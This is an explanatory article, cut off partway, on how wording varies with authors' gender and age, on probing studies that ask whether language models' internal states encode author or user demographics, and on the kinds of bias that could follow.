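# Do language models learn how wording varies with gender and age, and what bias follows?

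## How does wording differ with gender and age, and by how much?

How often people use particular words varies with gender and age. Teenagers write "homework" more than their parents do, women on social media type more hearts than men, and people use "we" more relative to "I" as they get older. Linguists and psychologists have measured such differences for decades. Wording whose frequency differs between groups of authors, such as women and men or younger and older people, can be called demographic-conditioned language. Language models, the programs behind assistants like ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text by all these groups, so they could learn the differences too. How much that could matter depends on how large the differences are and what causes them.

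### What a language model is

A language model assigns probabilities to words. After "she put the kettle on and made a cup of", a good one gives "tea" a high probability, "coffee" a lower one and "gravel" almost none. Engineers train it by hiding a word of a real text, comparing the model's probabilities with the word the author wrote, and adjusting the network's internal numbers to raise that word's probability slightly. They repeat this over billions or trillions of words. Engineers don't supply rules of grammar or information about who wrote each text, and training strengthens whatever makes the hidden word easier to predict.

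A pretrained language model is a Transformer network that has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained for a particular task. The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all current models, and it represents each word using the words around it. An encoder model, such as Google's BERT or Facebook's RoBERTa, learns by filling in masked words from the text on both sides. Its useful output is the list of numbers it computes for a text, which a smaller program can then use for tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word and is then trained further to hold a conversation and follow instructions.

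Unlike an encoder model such as BERT, a chat model writes to a particular person whose messages it has just processed, so it can go wrong in more ways. A result about BERT therefore doesn't by itself show how a chatbot behaves.

### The size of the differences

The classic count for gender is by Newman, Groom and colleagues (2008), in *Gender Differences in Language Use*. They pooled over 14,000 text files from 70 separate studies and counted words in standard categories. Women used more pronouns and more words about psychological and social matters. Men used more articles, numbers, long words and swear words. The averages differed in 35 categories, but most of the differences were small, with a Cohen's d of 0.20 or less. That means the average for women and the average for men lay within a fifth of a standard deviation of each other. Someone guessing an author's gender from one such category,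 and nothing else, would be right about 54% of the time. The gaps also seemed wider where people had a free hand, for instance when noting down their thoughts and feelings, as Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in their review, *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?*

In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) analyzed 15.4 million Facebook status updates from almost 75,000 volunteers. Instead of using predefined word categories, they correlated every reasonably common word and phrase with the writer's gender and age. Women used "excited", "love you" and hearts more, while men used more swear words and mentioned "xbox" more often. In a random subsample of 500 people, only seven words or phrases reliably distinguished women from men, compared with 1,489 in a subsample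 of 5,000 and 13,152 in one of 50,000. There are thousands of real differences, but nearly all are too small to detect in a study of ordinary size.

In the same Facebook data, the topics typical of each age group reflect its stage of life. Those aged 13 to 18 write about school and homework, those aged 19 to 22 about semesters and hangovers, those aged 23 to 29 about new jobs and, in a more reserved tone, beer, and those over 30 about sons and daughters. Use of "I" declines steadily with age, while use of "we" rises from about 22 on. Schler, Koppel, Argamon and Pennebaker assembled another much-used resource, *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, for a 2006 study of blogging. It holds 8,240 blogs by people aged 13 to 17, 8,086 by people aged 23 to 27 and 2,994 by people aged 33 to 47, with equal numbers of women and men in each group. Because the corpus leaves out the ages between these groups, it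 shows a sharper contrast than would be found among bloggers at large.

Both collections are snapshots, so they cannot separate the effects of age and generation. People who typed "lol" at twenty in 2010 are in their mid-thirties now and may well still type it. When a model's training text spans many years, the same word comes from authors of quite different ages.

Function words are grammatical words such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. Every writer needs them and few think about them, so researchers hoped they would reveal style whatever the subject. Their use does differ on average with gender and age, but the same difference can reflect either one. In the Facebook data, a high rate of articles is associated with being male and also with being older. An earlier analysis of blogs, which Schwartz and colleagues cite, found the same overlap more broadly. Features of wording typical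 of men became more common with age, while those typical of women became less common.

Topic words, such as "football" or "semester", show the most visible contrasts. In *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012) counted words in 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 American Twitter users, whose gender they inferred from first names. Men mentioned named entities (teams, products, celebrities) about 30% more often than women did, while women used emoticons and abbreviations about 40% more often than men did. Taboo words made up 0.69% of men's words and 0.47% of women's. Ordinary dictionary words hardly differed, at 74.9% for men and 74.2% for women. Articles were not among the gender markers, probably because the test compared the shares of women and men who used a word at least once, and almost everyone uses "the".

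There is much less evidence about syntax, the way sentences fit together. Most studies only count parts of speech or pairs of them. Knoeferle and colleagues describe one experiment on age that examines grammar. Older and younger adults told stories from pictures. When the story returned to an earlier character after a new one had come in, the older adults more often said "he" or "she", where the younger ones used a full noun phrase to avoid confusion. This is a difference in how people build a sentence, with the topic held constant. But it comes from a single task, and the same comparison found no difference between the groups in understanding written stories.

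### How small cues add up

Simple statistical classifiers guess gender well even though most single differences are this small. Schwartz and colleagues' classifier, which used words, phrases and automatically generated topics, was right for 91.9% of held-out Facebook users. Bamman and colleagues' was right for 88.0% of Twitter users. Both did much better than always guessing the larger group, which would have scored 62% on the Facebook users, who were mostly women, and 56% on the Twitter users, who were mostly men. For age, the correlation between predicted and actual years on Facebook was 0.84.

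Many weak cues can together give strong evidence of an author's group. Suppose a word is twice as common in group A as in group B, and the author is initially equally likely to belong to either, so the odds are 1:1. One occurrence of the word doubles the odds to 2:1, a 67% probability of group A. Five different words like this double the odds five times, to 32:1, or 97%. Facebook users in the study had written 4,129 words on average, enough to contain many weak cues.

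The multiplication is only valid if the cues are independent, meaning that within each group the presence of one word does not make the next more likely. If the five words were "semester", "campus", "professor", "dorm" and "exam", they would not be independent, because an author writing about university life tends to use several of them, whichever group the author belongs to. After the first word, the other four would add almost no evidence, so the odds would stay little better than 2:1. A classifier that multiplied the odds anyway would report 97% confidence and be wrong about one time in three.

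### The topic confound

That example illustrates the main difficulty in this field, the topic confound. Groups write about different subjects, so a difference in their wording may reflect subject rather than style. Genre, the kind of text someone is writing, causes the same problem.

Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and Genre Variation in Weblogs*, tested whether the use of function words in blogs varies with the writer's gender or with the genre. They used words that earlier machine-learning research had found to mark women's writing (personal pronouns) and men's (articles, demonstratives, numbers, "its" and the like). Their 127 blog entries were split about evenly between women and men and, within each gender, between diary entries and "filter" entries, which comment on news and other outside events. Diary entries contained more of the "female" words and filter entries more of the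 "male" ones. The writer's gender had no significant overall effect on the use of either list. In one man's diary entry, about 9% of the words were on the "female" list and 6% on the "male" list. In a woman's entry about the Iraq war, the figures were about 3% and 10%.

Some individual words still differed by gender once genre was fixed, but not in a consistent direction. Women used "we" more, as expected, but men used "you" more, though it was supposedly a female marker. Herring and Paolillo also fed 66 of the entries to the Gender Genie, a website built on the same research and meant to identify an author's gender from pasted text. It was right 45.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Its answers were right 61% of the time when read as guesses about genre, with "female" meaning diary.

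The entries came from only 44 blogs, and the Facebook evidence suggests that a sample this small could easily miss differences as small as most of those Newman and colleagues found. So the study is evidence against large gender differences in function words within a genre, but it doesn't rule out small ones. An experiment it cites supports this finding. Janssen and Murachver asked students to write passages on either a socioemotional or a political subject, and topic played the greatest role in how many "female" and "male" features they used.

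Topic words on Twitter show a similar pattern. Bamman and colleagues clustered users by vocabulary alone and got groups that looked like sports fans, political commentators or people in technology marketing. Several clusters were mostly male, but the women in them mentioned named entities at about their cluster's rate, well above the average for men overall. Men's higher overall use of named entities therefore seems to come from hobbies and jobs that involve a lot of names.

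Style can't always be separated from topic. Bamman and colleagues observe that "basketball", "bball" and "hoops" share a topic but differ in style. What people choose to talk about can also be part of their style.

Pretrained models are very good at recognising subject matter, which makes the confound with topic more pressing. In *Predicting gender and age categories in English conversations*, Liesenfeld, Parti and colleagues (2021) analysed transcripts of everyday British conversation. Some of the characteristic words were plainly topical, such as "football" and "quid" for men and "birthday" and "cake" for women. Other differences were not, such as young speakers laughing and swearing more and old speakers saying "er" and "um" more. A simple classifier using only words correctly identified gender for 71% of speakers and age group for 90%, though the age test compared only about 50 people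 under 19 with about 50 over 69. Adding laughter, pauses and particles such as "hm" raised the gender score to 81%.

The researchers then trained BERT, an encoder model, on the same task, and it scored 100% on both. But they had split some conversations between the training and test material, so recognising a conversation could have helped BERT. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how women and men, or the young and the old, speak.

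The correlations are still useful for guessing. If women write more diaries than men, diary words predict a female author as long as new text has the same mix of genres. The guess fails when that mix changes, and it also fails for individuals such as a woman who writes a politics blog or a man who keeps a diary.

### Authors who do not fit the average

In Bamman and colleagues' clusters, 1,242 men belonged to groups made up mostly of women and 1,052 women to groups made up mostly of men, together nearly a fifth of the authors in a sample balanced by gender. Some clusters also differed from the average for their majority gender. Women overall use more non-dictionary spellings ("yayyy", "haha") than men, but authors in the most female cluster, which was 90% women, used fewer than the average man. That cluster's most characteristic word was "hubs", for husband, and Bamman and colleagues suggest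 its members were older. The average for women therefore combined at least two groups that write quite differently, probably because of age.

Wording also varies with the gender of the people someone talks to. Among the tenth of women whose wording the classifier rated most typically female, 77% of regular Twitter contacts were women, compared with 40% among the tenth it rated least typically female. Men showed a parallel pattern. People adapt their wording to those they talk to and also choose whom they talk to, and these figures cannot separate the two effects. Either way, wording that is unusual for a person's gender is systematic, and more text from the same person would not make it disappear.

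Human readers face the same limit. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) built an online game in which players read 20 to 40 tweets by a Dutch Twitter user and guessed the user's gender and age. They collected 41,989 usable guesses about 200 users, an average of 210 each. The majority guess matched the user's recorded sex in 84% of cases, compared with 71% for a typical regular player and 69% for a simple word-based classifier. The crowd and the classifier were both wrong about 21 of the 200 users. Among players, 77% guessed that one 16-year-old boy was a girl. His tweets were full of hearts, and he mostly talked with female friends. The players interpreted these signs correctly by the usual conventions, which the boy did not follow. Many sociolinguists would add that two categories are too few for gender.

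The crowd's average guess of a user's age was off by 4.8 years. The errors grew with the user's age, and players almost always guessed older users too young. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because people feel the most pressure to write standard language during their working lives, between about 30 and 55, so a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old write more alike than a 15-year-old and a 20-year-old. Part of the pattern would arise anyway, because unsure players do best to guess near the middle, and players did also guess the youngest users too old. Only 32 of the 200 users were 40 or over, so the evidence about the people whom players misjudged most is thin.

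### Why predicting words could teach these habits

Nothing in a language model's training mentions gender or age. The correlations could still be of use to it, for a reason that a short formula makes exact. Write w for the next word, g for the author's group and "context" for the text so far. By the rules of probability,

p(w | context) = Σ p(w | g, context) × p(g | context), summed over the groups g.

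The probability of the next word is an average of its probabilities in each group, weighted by how likely the author is to belong to each group given what they have written so far. Cues in the earlier text change these weights. For example, two independent 2:1 cues for the same group move even odds to 4:1, which is a probability of 0.8.

If a word has probability 0.002 in group A and 0.001 in group B, the best prediction without any information about the group is 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0015. If the probability of group A is 0.8, the best prediction rises to 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0018, and certainty about group A would raise it only to 0.002. These gains are small compared with the effect of a change of subject, which can easily raise a word's probability a hundredfold. But training can still exploit a small gain that is available on many words in a training text of trillions.

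The topic confound also has an exact meaning here. If women and men who write diaries use "I" equally often, then once the context shows that the text is a diary, p("I" | g, context) is the same for both groups, and a better guess at the author's gender doesn't improve the prediction of "I". Group information helps only where the groups still differ given the rest of the context. Herring and Paolillo's result suggests that the remaining difference may be slight for function words.

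The formula also holds for any other division of authors, such as sports fans and new parents, and a division like that may predict words better than gender does. A network can produce the right probabilities without computing anything that corresponds to "the author is probably a woman". So there is a reason for models to absorb the correlations, but they may not store them as an estimate of the author's gender.

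### Three senses of bias

If models do absorb them, several different harms can follow, and the word "bias" covers them all.

A performance gap is a difference in how well a model works on text from different groups. Suppose that 80% of the training text in the example came from group B. If nothing in a text hints at the author's group, the best prediction for the word is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0012. This is close to group B's actual rate of 0.001 but far below group A's rate of 0.002, so the model works less well for group A's authors, although nobody intended it.

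A stereotype in output is a fault in what a model writes about people or in their voice. A model might turn a faint average tendency into a rule, making every woman effusive and having every pensioner mention grandchildren. Matching the averages does not fix this, because text that matches the average woman on Twitter still misrepresents the 1,052 women whose vocabulary grouped them with the men.

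A chat model treats users unequally when two people ask for the same thing and one gets a worse answer, or a different one without good reason, because of a guess about who they are. That guess could come from a stated age or just a style of typing. A model might interpret everyone's messages equally well and still treat users unequally, for example by giving a simpler explanation of a mortgage to someone who types hearts.

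## Do pretrained models' internal states carry an author's gender and age?

Learning how wording correlates with author group can help a model predict words. A model's internal numbers are unlabeled, and RoBERTa has over a hundred million of them, so researchers can't read them to check whether it has learned these correlations. They can instead train a second, much smaller program to guess the author's gender or age from what the model computes for a text. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) did this for eight encoder models.

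### How a probe works

An encoder model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a series of layers, 12 in the base version of RoBERTa and 24 in the large one. Each layer recalculates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens around it, so "bank" gets a different vector in a text about rivers than in a text about loans. A researcher can average all the token vectors after any layer to get a single vector for the whole text, with 768 numbers in the base version and 1,024 in the large one.

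A probe is a small classifier trained on such vectors. The researcher runs thousands of texts by authors whose gender is known through the model, labels each resulting vector with that gender, trains the probe on most of the labeled vectors and tests it on the rest. The model stays frozen, so training changes only the probe.

A classifier's accuracy can be attributed to pretraining only if the pretrained model stays frozen while the classifier is trained. In *Text2Gender*, Thakur and Tickoo (2023) trained BERT along with the classifier and reached 86.3% accuracy for gender on posts from the Blog Authorship Corpus. BERT could have learned the link between wording and gender from the 510,964 labelled blog posts used in that training.

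Even with a frozen model, a good probing score shows only that the information can be recovered from the model's internal states, not that the model uses it to fill in a masked word. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) repeats this caution from an earlier review of probing by Yonatan Belinkov.

### The SocioProbe experiments

Lauscher and colleagues used two collections of English texts. The first contains product reviews from the website Trustpilot, written by people who had stated their gender and age. The gender task uses 5,349 reviews and the age task uses 5,269, with groups of nearly equal size. The age task includes only people under 35 and people over 45, which makes it easier than guessing the age of an arbitrary reviewer.

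The second collection is *RtGender*, which Voigt, Jurgens and colleagues (2018) built to study how people respond to women and men online. It records the gender of whoever wrote the original post, so it can also be used to study the posts themselves. Lauscher and colleagues took 20,000 posts from each of four sources: the Facebook pages of members of the US Congress, the Facebook pages of other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness site Fitocracy. None of the four includes authors' ages, so all of *SocioProbe*'s evidence on age comes from about 5,000 reviews on one website.

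For comparison, the team added a task unrelated to authors, telling acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones. They tested two versions of RoBERTa and six of DeBERTa, a family of encoder models from Microsoft. The probe was a two-layer network, which they trained five times from different random starting points, averaging the scores.

### Counting bits as well as errors

A probe's accuracy can mislead, because a probe is a learning program and may learn much of the task itself. Voita and Titov (2020) give an extreme example in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They gave each word in a large corpus a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept every time it appeared. No model could have learned these tags from real text, so the probe could only memorise them. On the lowest layer of ELMo, an older pretrained model, the probe got 96.3% of the random tags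 right, compared with 93.7% of the genuine ones.

Their remedy, minimum description length probing, measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors of 100 reviews, but only Alice knows the authors' genders. She could send Bob one bit per review, 0 for a man and 1 for a woman, or 100 bits in total. She can use fewer bits if the vectors reveal something about gender. She sends the first 10 labels at one bit each. Then she and Bob separately train identical probes on those 10 reviews and use them to predict the next 30. By a standard result in information theory, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send a label that the probe gave probability p. That is 1 bit if p was 0.5, 0.32 bits if it was 0.8, and 3.3 bits if it was 0.1, so she needs many more bits when the probe is confidently wrong.

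Suppose that after 10 labels the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.6. The next 30 labels then take 30 × 0.74 = 22 bits. Alice and Bob retrain on all 40 reviews, the probability rises to 0.8, and the last 60 labels take 60 × 0.32 = 19 bits. The total is 10 + 22 + 19 = 51 bits, about half the original total.

A different model's vectors might make the pattern harder to find. Suppose its probe learns nothing from ten reviews, and after forty gives the correct label a probability of only 0.6. The total is then 10 + 30 + 44 = 84 bits. After training on all 100 reviews, the two probes might be equally accurate on new text, but their code lengths differ because one needed many more examples to reach that accuracy.

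In Voita and Titov's notation the online code length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | vectors of block i + 1), summed over i = 1 to S − 1.

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of texts in the first block, S is the number of blocks, and pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on everything sent through block i. On the tagging task, the genuine tags took 173,000 bits and the random ones 302,000, which corrects the ranking by accuracy that had put the random tags ahead.

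Lauscher and colleagues used this code alongside ordinary scores. Their paper's formula subtracts the probe's losses where it should add them, and the accompanying text loosely describes the probe as training on one block at a time, so Voita and Titov's version is the one to follow. The two measures mostly agreed about which models and texts were easier, so the results don't depend on which measure is used.

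### Public figures and members of Congress

*SocioProbe* reports its ordinary scores as F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R). Precision is the share of texts the classifier labels "woman" that women wrote. Recall is the share of women's texts that the classifier labels "woman". The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), here multiplied by 100.

With the large version of RoBERTa, the probe scored 80.68 for gender on Facebook posts by public figures and 57.32 on those by members of Congress. Lauscher and colleagues attribute the gap to formality, since people reveal less of themselves in formal writing. The topic confound is another possible explanation. Public figures work in many occupations, and if women and men are unevenly spread across them, the subject of a post is a clue to the author's gender. Members of Congress all have the same job, so occupation can't provide that clue. Their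 low score fits Herring and Paolillo's finding that gender differences in blogs shrank when genre was held constant.

*SocioProbe* doesn't specify whether the probe's F1 of 80.68 is for the women's texts, the men's, or the average of both, or report what a constant guess would have scored, so the result is hard to judge. Women wrote 67% of the public figures' posts in the full collection. If the sample kept that proportion, a program that always answered "woman" would have an F1 of 80.0 on the women's texts (precision 0.67, recall 1), practically the same as the probe. If the F1 is instead an average over both classes, a common choice when they are unequal, the same program would score 40.0, because its F1 for men is zero, and the probe's score would be strong. With the same averaging, always answering "man" for Congress would score about 43, so the probe's 57.32 there would be a modest improvement.

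The comparison between model families avoids this problem, because every model was tested on the same texts with the same measure. The newer DeBERTa-v3 models were much better than RoBERTa at separating acceptable from unacceptable sentences. They had no such advantage for gender and age, where the large RoBERTa did about as well as the large DeBERTa or better. So a model that handles grammar better doesn't necessarily carry more readable information about authors.

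### What the words alone would give away

The largest gap in *SocioProbe* is that it has no text-only baseline, which is the score a simple classifier gets from the words alone. The phrase "my husband" in a review is a strong hint about the reviewer's gender. The average of a text's token vectors preserves much of the information about which words it contains, so a probe could find that hint even if pretraining had taught the model nothing about how women and men write. Simple classifiers already did well on word counts from Twitter and Facebook, though they had far more text per author than a single post.

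The paper also doesn't test an untrained network, which is another way to find out what pretraining contributes. Voita and Titov showed why this comparison matters by keeping ELMo's lowest layer, which stores a vector for each word, and replacing everything above it with random numbers. A probe on the randomized network still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the original. Minimum description length separated the two more clearly, at 294,000 bits for the randomized network and 192,000 for the original. A code length also needs a baseline, because a short code for gender means only that the vectors make gender easy to predict, and word counts might do so too.

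The probe may also have learned to recognise individuals. Congress has 535 voting members, so 20,000 posts must include dozens by many of them. Lauscher and colleagues describe splitting the posts into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test, but mention no step to keep each author's posts in a single part. A probe trained on dozens of posts by one senator can classify another correctly by recognising the senator's state or favourite causes. Given the low score for Congress, this can't have helped much there, but it could have helped more with public figures, whose posts may be more distinctive. *Represented but misread* (2026) probes newer models for information about a text's authorship. It guards against this sort of shortcut by holding out whole groups of texts from the same source and repeating the test with shuffled labels.

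Lauscher and colleagues' scores show that a text's vectors carry information about its author's gender and, in one collection of reviews, age. Some or most of that information may come from the words in the text rather than from anything the model knows about gender or age. The scores therefore support a weaker conclusion than the paper's, which is that the work "unequivocally establishes" that pretrained models contain sociodemographic knowledge.

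### Does more training text help?

One experiment in *SocioProbe* tests what pretraining adds. When every model receives the same texts, the words alone give each probe the same clues, so differences in score must come from the models. The experiment compared MiniBERTas, small relatives of RoBERTa trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with the base version of RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion.

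Lauscher and colleagues report that the average F1 score rose with each increase in pretraining data, by 2.61 points from 1 million to 10 million words, 1.98 from 10 million to 100 million, 0.30 from 100 million to 1 billion, and 8.56 from 1 billion to 30 billion. The words of the test posts can't explain the total gain of more than 13 points, so pretraining does make gender and age easier to read from the vectors, whatever the missing baseline would have shown about the overall level of the scores. The paper averages over "all data sets" but doesn't make clear whether that includes the grammar task.

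Lauscher and colleagues conclude that models need very large amounts of text to acquire this knowledge, and that they learn it much more slowly than syntax. The sequence of gains is odd if only the quantity of text matters. Each of the first three steps multiplied the text by ten, and the gains shrank until the third step added only 0.30 points. The last step multiplied the text by thirty and added 5.8 points per tenfold increase, assuming the gain is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

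The training text also changed in kind at that point. The MiniBERTas learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa's text also includes news and many kinds of web pages. Wikipedia articles are impersonal and usually edited by several people, so they are a poor source for learning how younger and older reviewers write differently. Web pages contain more writing by one person about their own life and opinions, which is much closer to the posts in the test. The jump could come from thirty times more text, more suitable text, or both, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Comparisons with the 1-million-word model have a similar problem, because it is also a smaller network, with 6 layers where the others have 12.

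Researchers could test this by training a model on 1 billion words sampled from a mixture like RoBERTa's and comparing it with the existing 1-billion-word model. By the paper's estimates, this would cost about $20,000, a thirtieth of the cost of training on the full 30 billion words. If the new model scored close to RoBERTa, the main cause would be the kind of text rather than "large amounts of data".

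It is also unclear why the larger model scores higher. It might represent style better, or it might just be better at recognising that a post is about weightlifting or a new baby.

### Where in the network, and what further training erases

Lauscher and colleagues also ran the probe on every layer separately. Scores on the grammar task depended heavily on the layer. For gender and age, the higher layers tended to do somewhat better, but the differences were small compared with the variation between the five runs. In the base version of DeBERTaV3, the lower layers often did better. Multilingual versions of the same models, tested on the same English texts, scored slightly lower and showed much the same pattern.

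They interpret the nearly flat scores as a sign that the knowledge is spread across the network, and suggest that this is because people express age and gender in many ways, some grammatical and some not. Because the baseline is missing, a simpler explanation is also possible. To judge whether a sentence is grammatical, a model has to combine words, which it does gradually from layer to layer. But topic words and names for relatives are available from the first layer on. If the probe mostly relies on them, its scores should be nearly flat across the layers, as they were.

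Lauscher and colleagues also tested the effect of fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a specific task and changes its parameters. They took six copies of the large version of RoBERTa that others had fine-tuned, each for one task: labelling parts of speech, finding names, judging grammaticality, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions, and telling positive from negative opinions. They had expected some of this training to make author information easier to detect in the model's internal states, because earlier research had found that knowing an author's gender or age helps in judging sentiment.

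None of the six fine-tuning tasks improved the probe's scores for gender and age, and some lowered them. On the public figures' posts, the copies fine-tuned on sentiment and on sentence inference scored lower than the original model. Scores fell mostly in the last 5 to 10 of the 24 layers and changed little in the earlier ones. By comparison, fine-tuning for grammar judgements raised the grammar scores from the fifth layer on.

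A fine-tuned model uses its top layers to produce its answer, so a system built for sentiment may end up with less information about the author in those layers. The lower layers still hold that information, and a drop in a probe's score means only that it is harder to extract with that kind of probe. Training models directly on author groups has not been a simple way to add the information either. Lauscher and colleagues cite an attempt with multilingual models that mainly separated texts by language.

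### A replication with YouTube transcripts

Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić (2024), in *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models*, repeated the *SocioProbe* method on new data with more than two genders. They collected 6,172 video transcripts by 168 British and American YouTubers, whose gender they took from the public database Wikidata. The speakers were 79 cisgender men and 55 cisgender women (people who identify with the gender assigned to them at birth), 15 non-binary people, 13 trans women and 6 trans men. They chose the cisgender speakers to match the non-binary and trans speakers in nationality, age and audience size. They then cut the transcripts into short segments and used 6,478 from each group.

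On cisgender men and women alone, the probe scored an F1 of 0.81 with the large RoBERTa, or 81 on *SocioProbe*'s scale. The two classes were equal in size, so guessing would score about 0.5. With all five groups, chance was 0.2, nearly all the models passed 0.5, and the best reached about 0.7. So the vectors carry information about gender beyond the contrast between women and men. Cisgender women and non-binary speakers were the hardest to identify.

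Knupleš and colleagues also tested whether the probe was recognising individual speakers. For each speaker, they found the words that person used far more than everyone else, such as the sign-off "teehee" or the name of a games company that came up in many of their videos. They hid these words, about 14% of all tokens, and retrained the probe. The scores fell by only about 0.05 and stayed well above chance.

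That is better evidence than anything in *SocioProbe* that probes detect more than catchphrases and favourite topics, but it doesn't rule out recognition of individual speakers. Knupleš and colleagues split the data by segment, apparently without confining each speaker to either the training or the test set. All 6,478 segments by trans men come from six people, an average of more than a thousand each, so nearly every test segment from this group has many others by the same speaker in the training set. Masking doesn't remove a person's typical sentence length, favourite fillers or less distinctive interests. If recognising speakers were the whole explanation, groups with few speakers should be the easiest to identify. Trans men and trans women fit that pattern, but the 79 cisgender men were also easy to identify and the 15 non-binary speakers were hard. Testing the probe on speakers absent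 from the training set would settle this.

In the replication, Knupleš and colleagues report code lengths of around 300 for cisgender men and women, and they estimate similar ones from the charts in *SocioProbe*. These figures must be on some scale other than bits. Each label the probe gets wrong adds at least one bit to the code, because the probe gave the right label a probability of at most 0.5. The probe gets about a fifth of over 10,000 training segments wrong, so the code should be some 2,000 bits or longer. The published figures can therefore be used to rank models, but not to measure how much the vectors shorten the code.

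All of these results concern encoder models from 2019 to 2021. Most probes of newer models have looked for something slightly different. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) probed a small Meta chat model and found wording associated with women or men in its early layers. GPT-4 had rewritten the prompts to contain that wording, so the labels describe a style, not an author's gender. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used conversations by real people with known backgrounds. Its probes of two chat models beat simple guessing in some of the later layers, but the best F1 was only about 70 out of 100, even with two equally sized classes.

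## Do chat models form a picture of the user, and would a probe show it?

If a chat model's internal states contain a guess about the user, that guess could affect what the model writes to them. In 2024 a Harvard team led by Yida Chen used probes to look for such guesses in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta. The probes identified a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. But chat models played the users in these conversations, and simple word counts do about as well on the same text, so the scores are not strong evidence that the model forms a picture of its user.

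### The probes and the dashboard

A chat in Portuguese illustrates what the team was looking for. Many Portuguese adjectives have a masculine or feminine ending that matches the person they describe. In their talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, team members Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) describe a chat in which ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user until the user mentioned wearing a dress, and a feminine one afterwards. The network might have estimated the user's gender, or the word "dress" might simply have made feminine endings more likely.

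Conversations with users of known gender and age are scarce, so the team had chat models role-play the users. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *What Kind of User Are You?*, which extended the work to several open models. They used four age groups (child, adolescent, adult and older adult) and two genders. They had to drop a non-binary category, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

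The probes are linear, meaning that each one multiplies the numbers in a vector from the model by a set of weights and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible vectors, for example from "male" to "female".

The 2024 study used two sets of probes, as Garg (2026) explains in *How High Is 0.6?*, a reanalysis of four influential probing studies. "Reading" probes use the model's state after an added prompt about the user, and they produced the 94% to 98% results. "Control" probes use the state at the end of the user's own message and reached 91% to 96%. Control probes are better evidence that the model guesses without being prompted to, because the added prompt may itself cause the model to make the guess.

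The dashboard displayed the probes' guesses beside the chat and let users change them. A user classified as male could set the gender to female, and the program would then shift the model's internal states in that direction. Viégas and Wattenberg report that people in an early user study were very interested but also surprised that a chatbot might have such a model of them, and that they became more distrustful. Five felt some discomfort. One preferred being able to see and adjust the guesses to having them work invisibly.

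### What word counts achieve

*SocioProbe* had no text-only baseline, and neither did the published scores for LLaMa2Chat. Garg supplied one, using the conversations the Harvard team released, between 2,900 and 4,500 for each attribute. The baseline classifier counts single words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters, and gives less weight to those that occur in many conversations. It doesn't use a language model.

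| Attribute | Always guessing the most common group | Word and character counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe falls within the baseline's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the baseline. The count-based baseline worked about as well when Garg used only the user's side of the conversation, so the clues were in what the role-played users wrote. A chat model told to play a teenager tends to mention school, and a classifier can learn that pattern without understanding people.

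Garg also proposes a way of putting probe scores from different studies on one scale:

normalized score = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Suppose a probe scores 80%, word counts score 60%, and the ceiling is 100%. The normalized score is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1.00 − 0.60) = 0.5, which means the probe recovers half of what word counts missed. If word counts had also scored 80%, the same probe's normalized score would be 0.

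The formula becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100%. With a baseline of 98%, a probe that scores 99% gets 0.5 and one that scores 97% gets −0.5, although the difference could easily be chance. For the user attributes, Garg therefore relies on the plain comparison in the table.

Some well-known probes pass the same test. Classifiers based on word and character counts, trained on statements about which number is larger, did no better than chance at telling true translations from false ones. Probes on Llama 2 with the same training were right 97% of the time. The chat-user scores fail the test because the conversations contain so many clues that a probe has almost no room to do better.

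Garg states that the role-played users were meant to reveal the attribute, so the accuracies don't show whether LLaMa2Chat has a picture of its user. A test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Garg infers that some of the clues it learned reflect the style of the model that wrote the conversations. That is plausible for age and status, because a classifier trained and tested only on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached 93% and 97%. But that classifier reached only 77% for gender, so most of the fall in the gender score seems to be because the women and men in Llama-2-Chat's conversations are harder to tell apart.

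### Names, jobs and a Rolls-Royce

One way to avoid Garg's objection is to train a probe on one kind of clue and test it on another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, did this with four open models from France, China and the United States, with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. They trained probes on 2,500 short messages in which users stated their gender, race and class, then tested the probes on messages that gave only a name, a job or a taste, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you".

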